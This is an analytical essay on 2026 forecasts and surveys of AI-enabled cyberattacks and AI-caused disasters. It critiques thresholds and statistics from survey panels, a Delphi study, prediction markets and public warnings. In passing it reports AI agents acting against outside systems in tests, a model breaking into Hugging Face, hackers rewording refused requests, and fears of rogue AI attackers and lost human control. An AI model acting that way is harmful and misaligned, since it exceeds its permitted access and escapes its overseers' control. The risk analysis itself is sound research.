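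The tests of 2026 can't settle the question, because GovAI's threshold is about what people can do with a model's help. AISI tested what models do by themselves inside one network, and Zorz notes that it did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. Breaking into a particular company also differs from writing code that works on 10 million computers. Even tests of exploit-writing often require less than GovAI's definition does. One test in Epoch AI's index, for example, uses flaws in a part of a web browser. A model can earn a full score by gaining control of a restricted area of the browser, whereas an elite exploit must give an administrator's control without the victim even opening a page.

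Tests closer to real conditions are less conclusive. In September, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, "Elite". Irregular's use of that word may not match GovAI's.

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical", its most dangerous level of hacking ability, is in most respects stricter than GovAI's. One way for a model to reach it is to develop working exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model that could do that could surely help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said its preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

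Restricted access is now the main obstacle, but only a partial one. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of stopping an attack is different from this refusal rate, because a hacker can reword a refused request, but a long project needs many answers and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice. Respondents to the GovAI survey expected safeguards to work mainly against less skilled people, who include many of the lone hackers in the threshold.

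Safeguards on one company's model also don't affect models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restricting access gains a few months at most. If they are right, a downloadable equivalent of April's Mythos will arrive well before 2029. If it arrives in 2027 and proves good enough, the superforecasters' median will be about two years too late and the experts' about four. One miss would not discredit the forecasters, since even well-calibrated medians should be too late half the time. But it would be in the same direction as their misses on mathematics and programming, and there is now little reason to plan around 2031.

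When AI passes the threshold, the effect may not be visible at first. If the annual chance of a $10 billion worm tripled from 5% to 15%, there would still be an 85% chance of no such worm in the first year. The sceptics who were reassured by the uneventful launch of GPT-5.5 had only a few weeks of evidence.

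## Surveys in 2026 that put dates on an AI-caused disaster

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger group about AI-driven disasters of any kind, not only those caused by computer worms. The typical expert thought one was more likely than not by 2050. Two other surveys published that year used different thresholds, and one of them seems at first to contradict this result.

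### Who is on the panel

The Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about monthly since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, explains that little earlier work had mapped the full range of views among experts and the public. At launch the panel had about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had been unusually engaged participants in earlier research, and the Institute weights their answers to match the American population.

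The experts' profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. The Institute compared the four groups' forecasts in the first three waves and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work at AI companies. But none of the four groups is for people who run power grids, waterworks or hospitals, whose knowledge is important for judging how infrastructure might fail.

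### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

In Wave 9 of its survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds by 2035.

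The superforecasters gave the higher figure, although in the 2022 tournament they had put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than a sixth of the AI experts' estimate. Their doubts apparently concern the most extreme outcomes, not disasters of a more familiar size.

The threshold's two criteria, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, are very unequal. American regulators typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so 50 deaths equate to less than 1% of $100 billion. An event will therefore nearly always meet the death criterion first. A single airliner crash caused by an AI system would be enough. The NotPetya cyberattack caused $10 billion in damage and no known deaths, so it would fall well short even if AI had written the malware.

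Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems that use AI came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking gives some support to concern about infrastructure, but it doesn't show how likely an infrastructure disaster is. The chance must be lower than the 62% figure, which covers every route, including a drone that attacks the wrong building. If infrastructure errors and cyberattacks made up half of the risk, for instance, the experts' figure for 2031 would fall from about 15% to about 8%.

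### From 2050 back to 2031

That 15% comes from multiplying the chance that the event happens by 2050 by the chance that it comes early if it does:

chance by 2031 = 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

chance by 2035 = 0.62 × 0.50 = 31%

These figures imply an 84.5% chance of no disaster by the end of 2031 and a 69% chance of none by the end of 2035. If none has happened by the end of 2031, the chance of avoiding one for the next four years is therefore 0.69 ÷ 0.845, or about 82%. The fourth root of that is 0.951, so the hazard averages 4.9% a year.

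| Period | Experts: total chance by the end | Experts: annual hazard | Superforecasters: total chance by the end | Superforecasters: annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.0% | 17.5% | 3.4% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 4.9% | 35% | 5.8% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 3.9% | 70% | 5.0% |

If "by 2031" means the start of that year, the experts' first hazard rises to 3.7%. Either way, it is far below what the executives in the Tech Times UK story reportedly expect for the coming year. The hazard is an average over several years, so the respondents may have expected a lower risk in 2027 and a higher one in 2031.

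The hazard peaks in the early 2030s and then falls. Respondents may expect defences to catch up. They may also be unsure how dangerous AI is, in which case the fall is sensible, because reaching 2035 without a disaster would be a sign that the risk was lower than they had feared. Or their figures for long periods may simply be too low, as Tetlock and colleagues found in old forecasts.

If the hazard is steady after 2035, the total chance passes 50% in about 2044 for the experts and 2041 for the superforecasters.

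These calculations treat the median answers as if one person had given them, which can make the result badly wrong. Here are two invented groups of three forecasters each. In both, the median chance of a disaster by 2050 is 62%, and the median chance that it happens by 2035, if it happens by 2050 at all, is 50%. Multiplying the medians gives a 31% chance by 2035.

| | Chance by 2050 | Chance it comes by 2035, if it happens | Chance by 2035 |
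|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| | 62% | 20% | 12% |
| | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Group 2 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| | 62% | 80% | 50% |
| | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The middle forecaster in the first group actually gives 15% by 2035, and the middle forecaster in the second gives 45%. To avoid the problem, the Institute would have to multiply each respondent's two answers before taking the median. Some respondents may also have answered the question about dates by assuming that a disaster happens at some point, not necessarily before 2050. In that case, their probabilities of a disaster by 2031 and 2035 would be higher than this method suggests.

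### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

In Wave 9, respondents also forecast the risk of a catastrophe on the scale used in the 2022 tournament, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without assuming either scenario.

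| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% |

By 2100 the experts' figures reach 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In both columns, the figure that assumes no particular pace of progress is about a quarter of the way from the slow-progress figure to the rapid-progress one, so the answers are at least consistent with one another.

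Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. But some of the fivefold difference could come from fiercer competition between companies or weaker regulation, which might accompany rapid progress, so slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four fifths.

The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a figure for 2050 that was less than half of what the tournament's experts had given four years earlier. The difference probably reflects who answered more than growing optimism, since many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

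Most of the experts think AI will probably cause a disaster (62%) but is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity (2%). Some of them expected a smaller disaster to frighten governments into imposing protective rules before a larger one could happen.

### The study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, gives figures that look much more alarming. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. In the later rounds, the researchers filled in each person's previous answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

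The study divided the dangers of AI into 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, experts estimated how likely five levels of harm were over the next five years, according to MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the project. They divided 100 points among the levels, which ran from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that nobody took new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions.

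Respondents gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if no new precautions are taken. They put the chance at 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) for cyberattacks and weapons, a category that includes biological weapons and autonomous drones. With precautions, that estimate fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%.

These answers seem impossible to reconcile with Wave 9. The panel's experts gave about a 15% chance by 2031 for all AI dangers combined, with a threshold of 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance by late 2030 for just one of 24 dangers, with a threshold of a million deaths.

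### Why the worse outcome looks more likely

Comparing the definitions resolves much of the contradiction between the two surveys. Their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000, but their dollar thresholds are the same, so an expert who was thinking mainly of financial losses was applying the same standard in both.

The Delphi study also had more ways to reach the top level. It used ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy, and told experts to go by whichever was worst. A "total surveillance state" would count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody and cost nothing, and Wave 9 had no equivalent.

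The infrastructure scale is lenient. Its top level is "continental to global infrastructure collapse", but the researchers' example is "multiple countries without power", which describes the Iberian blackout of April 2025. If the example is taken literally, a similar blackout caused by AI would count as catastrophic in the Delphi study but, judging by the deaths and costs reported for the Iberian one, would not count in Wave 9.

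It is also unclear whether the harm has to come from a single event. Axios described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the scale did not require one, and some experts clearly added up separate losses. One wrote that financial scams using AI "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is presumably $100 billion divided by five years. The researchers also seem to have thought partly in yearly totals. They first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already did more damage than that every year.

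An expert's forecast depends heavily on whether they add up losses from separate incidents or consider a single disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute cites FBI figures of nearly $21 billion for losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion, even if losses didn't grow and no single attack stood out. An expert who counted totals, and who expected AI to play a part in most fraud, should have given a probability close to 100%. Another who had a single disaster in mind might reasonably have given 2%, and averaging the two answers wouldn't estimate the probability of either outcome.

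Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Institute reports medians, and a worried minority can raise a mean much more than a median. If seven out of ten experts give a risk a 5% chance and the other three give it 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 21.5%, the same as the highest figure in the study. The real answers are probably skewed in the same way, since the researchers found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. The minority might be right, so the skew doesn't make the mean wrong, but it does make it hard to compare with a median.

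The five-box format may also have raised the figures. People who must divide a total among several labelled boxes tend to put something in each, and someone who spread the points evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%. This might help explain why even toxic content got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after precautions.

The experts who responded may have been more worried than most of their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and only 20% of them completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. Asking people only about their own specialities could also raise the figures, since people who choose to study a danger are likely to take it seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

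They also say their results are within "an order of magnitude" of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard for a figure like 21%, because 2.1% would also meet it.

### How the Delphi figures travelled

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks to conclude that a catastrophe is likely, because the experts never estimated the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But some of them overlap by definition. AI that can hack, for example, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks".

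Experts in the survey covered by International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) gave, on average, about a 20% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe. A headline in the article misreported this as "one in five" scientists thinking that AI could develop such capabilities. It treated a probability as a share of respondents, which is the reverse of reading Pew's 61% of respondents as a probability.

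Neil Thompson, one of the study's authors, said in a University of Queensland press release (2026) that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks this high as intolerable. They certainly would, but engineers in those industries calculate their risks from records of failures and detailed models of how a plant or aircraft can break down. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Peter Slattery, another author, was more cautious, saying in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results show what experts think deserves attention now.

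### Power, water and payments

The Delphi experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. They rated information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. However, the sectors don't match the usual divisions of critical infrastructure. MIT's definitions put electricity and water companies in a category with shops and warehouses, and telephone networks in the information sector with publishers and film studios. Much of the information sector's high rating comes from disinformation and loss of privacy, so it can't be used to judge how vulnerable telephone networks are to outages.

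The finance category is more useful because it includes payment processors, and experts rated it highly vulnerable to fraud and to security flaws and failures in AI systems. For health care, they were most concerned about privacy, discrimination and excessive trust in AI.

The experts in the study rated "AI infrastructure providers" among the least vulnerable, though they thought these companies were exposed to cyberattacks. The term refers to companies that supply computing power and data, so the rating does not show that the power grid is safe.

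The written comments address infrastructure more directly than the ratings do. One expert gave a 5% chance of severe harm from fraud because criminals might use AI to trick someone with privileged access to a hospital, power grid or water system. Another thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI ran critical national systems without a backup. A third expected that by 2030 the best models could do 40 to 80 hours of an engineer's work unaided, enough for a sustained attack on infrastructure. Burnham reports a similar argument from Slattery, who said that most modern infrastructure depends on software and that coding and hacking are among AI's fastest-growing abilities.

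### National security specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026 and launched the results at an event in September. Nearly half of the specialists had worked for the Defense Department and about a fifth for the intelligence agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supported and partnered on the project. Its involvement alone doesn't show that the answers were biased.

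According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths. If the other 60% gave lower figures, the median was below 5%, but the average could have been anything from 2% to about 43%, depending on their exact answers.

The think tank also reports that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk "at or above" the level they considered acceptable. That figure includes anyone who put the risk exactly at that level, so the share who thought it too high may be smaller.

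These specialists' median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032, compared with 2050 for the panel's experts, whose forecasts used a very strict definition. A third of the specialists expected humans to permanently lose control of AI within ten years.

On infrastructure, their answers fit what happened in Ukraine and in the laboratory tests of 2026. Most thought AI would make attacks on poorly defended systems faster, more frequent and easier, rather than produce new kinds of attack. Although 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence, 57% thought attackers would benefit more in the near term. When the think tank asked whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI attacker, nobody was highly confident, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

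With the thresholds together, the surveys look more compatible than their headlines:

| Survey | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2026 to 2050 | median of 62% |
| Delphi study, cyberattacks and weapons | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or comparable harm of another kind | 2025 to 2030 | mean of 21% |
| National security specialists | 10 million deaths | 2026 to 2050 | 40% gave at least 5% |
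| Panel's experts | More than 10% of humanity | 2026 to 2050 | median of 2% |

The three surveys that run to 2050 give lower figures for worse events, as one would expect, but two of them surveyed the same people, so the pattern does not come from three independent groups. The Delphi study differs in giving a high figure for a period of only five years, and its definitions explain much of that.

### A corrected error and other objections

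An early report from the panel shows how easily such results can be misreported, even when everyone answers carefully. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers noticed that the Institute had instead described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality.

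A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win, so a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid might still answer 15% because they expected 15% of the panel to misjudge it. A scenario can also be the closest match without most of its details coming true. The Institute corrected the wording of its report. The mistake doesn't affect the 62%, because Wave 9 asked directly for the probability of an event.

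Critics also object that experts are not calibrated well enough for their dates to mean much, and that surveys should concentrate on finding out why experts disagree. The panel does collect written reasons, which are often more useful than the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found in late 2025 that AI had done better on tests than most panel members expected. That gives the critics some support, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the members' disaster forecasts are.

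Waiting a few years won't show whether the public's or the experts' forecast is right. If the public's 35% reflects a constant yearly risk, it implies about a 9% chance of a disaster by the end of 2031, compared with the experts' 15.5%. No disaster by then would favour the public's figure by only 1.07 to 1, while a disaster would favour the experts' by about 1.7 to 1.

The answers are also getting old. The Delphi experts finished in November 2025, before Claude Mythos. The panel finished Wave 9 a month before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. Neither group had seen AI take over the UK AI Security Institute's best-defended test network. Some respondents would presumably give higher figures now.

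As a partial remedy, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard in September 2026 on which several leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks, including cyber risks, every week. Each model searches the web and produces a probability with a short explanation. The Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) notes that the best models are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters on a standard set of questions. However, people can check the answers to those questions fairly soon. A model that searches for the risk of an AI disaster is also likely to find the Institute's own surveys, so if the dashboard agrees with the panel, that will be weak evidence that either is right.

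## Short-range forecasts: crowd questions and the warnings of late 2026

Most of the surveys' forecasts run to 2050, but other forecasts cover only a few months or a year. Two crowd questions about attacks that use AI have already closed, both with the answer "No". In the autumn of 2026, a Nobel laureate, a hedge fund and dozens of mostly unnamed executives and officials warned of serious trouble within 18 months.

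### What it would have taken for a "Yes"

The RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its question about AI-enabled attacks by states on 19 December 2025 and closed it on 1 July 2026, after 67 people had made 327 forecasts. The crowd's final estimate was a 4% chance, and no attack met the criteria.

The question was lenient about the size of the disruption, but an attack had to meet five conditions at once:

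| Condition | What was enough | What did not count |
|---|---|---|
| AI played a substantial part | Credible reports that called the attack "AI-assisted" or something similar | An attack in which nobody noticed the AI |
| A state was behind it | A major security firm's assessment that the group had state ties | Criminals and activists without such ties |
| It disrupted infrastructure | A two-hour outage, or a loss of more than $1 million | Pure spying, or a shutdown that an operator ordered as a precaution |
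| The disruption was in one of 19 countries | Damage there, even if the attackers were aiming elsewhere | Damage confined to Ukraine, Spain or Poland |
| All of this happened before 1 July 2026 | An attack in January that a security firm explained in March | An attack in June that nobody linked to a state until August |

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out roughly 80–90% of a spying campaign. A similar campaign during the question's six months would have met the conditions on AI and state involvement, but it would not have counted because it would have disrupted nothing. RAND also cites a survey in which half of the respondents at infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. An AI-written phishing email could count as such an attack, so the survey result is compatible with a "No".

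The list of countries matters because Ukraine is not in the G20. RAND cites 4,315 cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure in 2024, yet an AI-assisted blackout in Kyiv would have counted only if the damage had spread to a listed country, as NotPetya's did. The deadline also left little time to attribute an attack. The White House took nearly eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, longer than RAND's question was open, though the question also accepted attribution by security firms, which can be faster.

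Conditions like these multiply. Suppose that a forecaster saw a 50% chance of a state disrupting infrastructure in a listed country during those six months, a 40% chance that someone credible would identify the state in time, and a 20% chance that the reports would also describe a substantial use of AI:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%

This forecaster would answer 4% while thinking a disruptive attack by a state as likely as not.

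Another reason not to read much into the 4% is that it was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed. Almost no time remained for an attack, so people were mainly judging whether something already in the news would qualify. The estimate's Brier score of 0.0016 is excellent, but a good score is easy to get that close to the deadline.

Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' forecasts, asked in *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) whether a major attack would make important use of large language models before 2025. The final estimate from 132 forecasters was 0.4%, and the question closed on 31 December 2024 with the answer "No".

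### AI accidents before 2032

Metaculus has also asked about accidents. In January 2025, the 136 forecasters on *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage by then. The damage threshold is low. CrowdStrike's faulty update, which did not involve an AI malfunction, cost more than five times as much by one estimate. Forecasters on a second question, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, gave 25% in early 2025 and 40% by that October.

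For both questions, the AI has to behave unexpectedly, so an attack that a person ordered doesn't count. Accidents caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system, don't count either. That could exclude many real accidents, since investigators of an industrial disaster can usually find someone who was negligent.

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. In early 2025, its traders gave a 32% chance that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, including through deliberate misuse. In another set of questions, about AI that acts maliciously or recklessly without orders, they gave a 55% chance of a disaster that killed at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance of one that killed at least 10,000. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any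 disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each question, so a single bet could have caused the contradiction, and no one had corrected it.

A larger contradiction appears when these figures are set beside the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey:

| Forecast | What counts | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 80% |
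| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 40% |
| Manifold, early 2025 | Any AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2029 | 32% |
| Panel's experts, mid-2026 | Any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2031 | about 15% |

Every disaster that meets Metaculus's higher threshold would also meet the panel's, so the panel's figure ought to be the highest of the last three, but it is less than half of each of the other two. The panel also answered later, after models had become much better at hacking, which should have raised its figure further.

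Part of the gap may arise because 15% is the product of two medians, but most of it is probably due to differences between the groups of people. Visitors to forecasting sites choose which questions to answer, and those who choose AI disasters may be unusually worried. They also have little to gain from accuracy on a question that won't close for years. This doesn't show that the panel is right, but it does mean that no single estimate of AI accidents represents forecasters as a whole.

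The Metaculus question closest to infrastructure is whether a cyberattack on AI systems will cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. The forecast was 9% in October 2025. A blackout caused by a hacker who used AI to break into a grid company would not count, though that now looks more likely than an attack on AI systems.

### Six to 12 months

The autumn's warnings began on 9 October with an Axios story, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi reported that many people in the AI industry expected "a major event" in the next six to 12 months, and that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the public anger that would follow. They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

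Tech Times UK's headline presented this as what AI companies expect. But Curi attributes the date to individuals, and OpenAI, the only company quoted, said it rehearses a range of scenarios which "are not treated as inevitable". The story gives no evidence for the six-to-12-month timeframe and no threshold for "major".

The insiders may know about abilities or near misses that outsiders don't. They also have little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that would turn the public against their companies. But their motives are mixed. Curi reports that the planning is largely "racing to educate" members of Congress, and that the companies hope to influence the laws that would follow a disaster.

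### Hinton's "Chernobyl"

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In an interview The Guardian published on 3 November, he said, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he imagined an AI-powered attack on electricity generation, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The attack would cause "a massive brownout" that disabled power grids or the world's financial system for a long time. Hinton thought the world would recover, and that the shock might make its leaders pay attention.

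Part of Hinton's evidence was that AI agents had acted against outside computer systems during tests. That is a good reason to take seriously the risk of damage that no one ordered, but it doesn't explain why a blackout should come by the end of 2027 rather than in 2030. Hinton also gave no probability. If no blackout comes by then, he will have been wrong if "we'll see" meant that he was nearly certain, as he was wrong in an earlier forecast about the end of radiology, but the result will prove very little if he meant that a blackout could easily happen.

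On 20 November, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported on another interview with him. Two outlets had now carried the warning, but both were reporting the same man's opinion.

### One chance in three

Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, gave the only warning with both a probability and a deadline. Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* on 13 November that the fund was managing money assuming a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year".

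That is about eleven times the 3% annual hazard implied by the panel's answers for the period up to 2031. The two forecasts may concern different events, because Attar and Habib don't define "economically destabilizing". An attack that closed several large banks for a week might qualify even if it cost far less than $100 billion. If the forecasts did concern the same event, a year without one would be only about 1.5 times as likely under the panel's forecast as under Bridgewater's, while an attack would be about 11 times as likely under Bridgewater's.

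A probability used for managing money also needn't be a best guess. A fund that would lose heavily in an attack might reasonably plan for a higher risk than its analysts believe in. Attar and Habib say that investors who wait for clear proof of damaging attacks will be too late, which is a sound rule for trading but not for deciding what is true. They don't explain how they got from their data to one in three.

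Bridgewater's figure also implies a two-in-three chance that no such attack will happen by November 2027. It is therefore much less alarming than what Hinton and Curi's insiders said, taken literally, though journalists have presented them together.

### More than 50 leaders

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), published on 22 November, contains the broadest warning. VandeHei and Allen had spoken to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, including some who want to speed AI up and some who want to stop it. All agreed that cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure would be constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive for the next 18 months (until about May 2028).

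Most of the AI and government leaders expected at least small attacks and feared much larger ones. The best case they described was a series of random outages in which people lose access to their bank or to air travel for a day. All of that could happen without any single event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion, so this is a warning of frequent disruption rather than catastrophe. VandeHei and Allen write that they aren't trying to forecast.

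The agreement of all 50 people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because journalists chose them and many of them probably talk to one another. One of the few named, Horacio Rozanski, runs Booz Allen, which sells security services. The column, which appeared in Axios, also quotes Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate, and Axios had already published the insiders' estimate of six to 12 months. Treating that autumn's four warnings as separate would count some of the same opinions more than once.

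A joint letter from more than 100 companies is even vaguer. It warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. A company that really expected heavy attacks on hospitals and waterworks within months might be expected to offer them something specific.

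### Earlier forecasts from Goldilock and Gartner

Two companies had given dates before the autumn. In January 2025, the British security start-up Goldilock predicted that "agentic malware" would exist within two years, according to Axios' *AI will supercharge cyber weapons within two years, experts warn*. Like Stuxnet, this software would spread through a network, but it would also find new targets on its own and change to avoid detection. Goldilock sells a remote switch that disconnects an operator's servers when an attack begins, so it profits if power companies believe the forecast.

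The forecast has nonetheless proved fairly accurate. It concerned what AI would make possible, and by December 2026 models were breaking into well-protected test networks without help. But Attar and Habib wrote in November that real attackers were not yet widely using fully autonomous methods and that a person was still involved. Goldilock's commercial interest was a reason to look for better evidence, but it didn't make the prediction wrong.

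Network World's *AI will likely shut down critical infrastructure on its own* (2026) reports a forecast by Gartner, which sells research and advice to technology executives. Gartner predicted that by 2028 a badly configured AI system will accidentally shut down essential national systems in at least one major country. One consultant gave the example of an AI that monitors a pressure valve. If the normal readings drift slowly, the system may treat the change as noise, while an experienced engineer would recognise a developing fault.

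That is a believable way for an accident to start, but for it to happen by the predicted date, operators would have to give AI control of something nationally important very soon, and most of them still use it for advice. An ordinary outage could also seem to confirm the prediction. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster said the next great failure might come from a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal point, all of which caused outages long before AI. If a bad update shut down a national payments system that happened to include some machine learning, Gartner could say it had been right.

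| Who gave the forecast | What they expect | Latest date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldilock, January 2025 | Malware that adapts and finds its own targets | January 2027 | None |
| Gartner, early 2026 | A badly configured AI shuts down a major country's infrastructure | 2028 | None |
| AI industry insiders, October 2026 | A major event, most likely a cyberattack | October 2027 | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2026 | A long brownout or financial shutdown | December 2027 | None |
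| Bridgewater, November 2026 | An economically destabilizing attack | November 2027 | One in three |
| More than 50 leaders, November 2026 | Constant and highly disruptive attacks | May 2028 | None |

None of these dates has passed. Only Bridgewater's forecast could receive a Brier score, and only after someone defined "economically destabilizing." The World Economic Forum's two-year forecast of 2023 had the same defect.

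### Whether attackers are winning

Bridgewater's case depends on three trends. Attar and Habib collected news reports, company filings and public disclosures of cyber incidents, and found that both the number of incidents and the share attributed to AI had risen steeply. They also found that the number of zero-days in use (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists) had roughly doubled since capable models became free to download. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from a month to 11 days.

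The incident count is the weakest of the three. Journalists report more attacks when attacks are in the news, and investigators who expect to find AI are more likely to mention it. Attar and Habib also adjusted the figures for attacks that victims had not yet reported, so the most recent and steepest part of the curve is partly an estimate.

They date the surge to the release of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, according to MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026). The timing fits, and the model is cheap, at $1.40 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) compared with as much as $10 for American rivals. But the timing alone doesn't show that attackers used it. Defenders were publishing record numbers of fixes in the same months, and each fix shows attackers where a flaw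 was. Defenders also use such models. Hugging Face turned to an earlier version, GLM 5.2, when it was attacked.

The fall to 11 days is more worrying for infrastructure. A North American grid company can follow the rules and still take 70 days to install a fix, which was already too slow when attackers took a month on average. Part of the fall could come from a change in the mix of flaws, if the average includes those that attackers exploited on the day of disclosure. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw in ten at once and take 30 days to exploit each of the others, the average is 27 days. If they exploit five of the ten at once, the average drops to 15 days, although the other five still take 30 days each. Defenders would still have to deal with the flaws that attackers exploit at once.

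Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that more than 100,000 flaws were publicly recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

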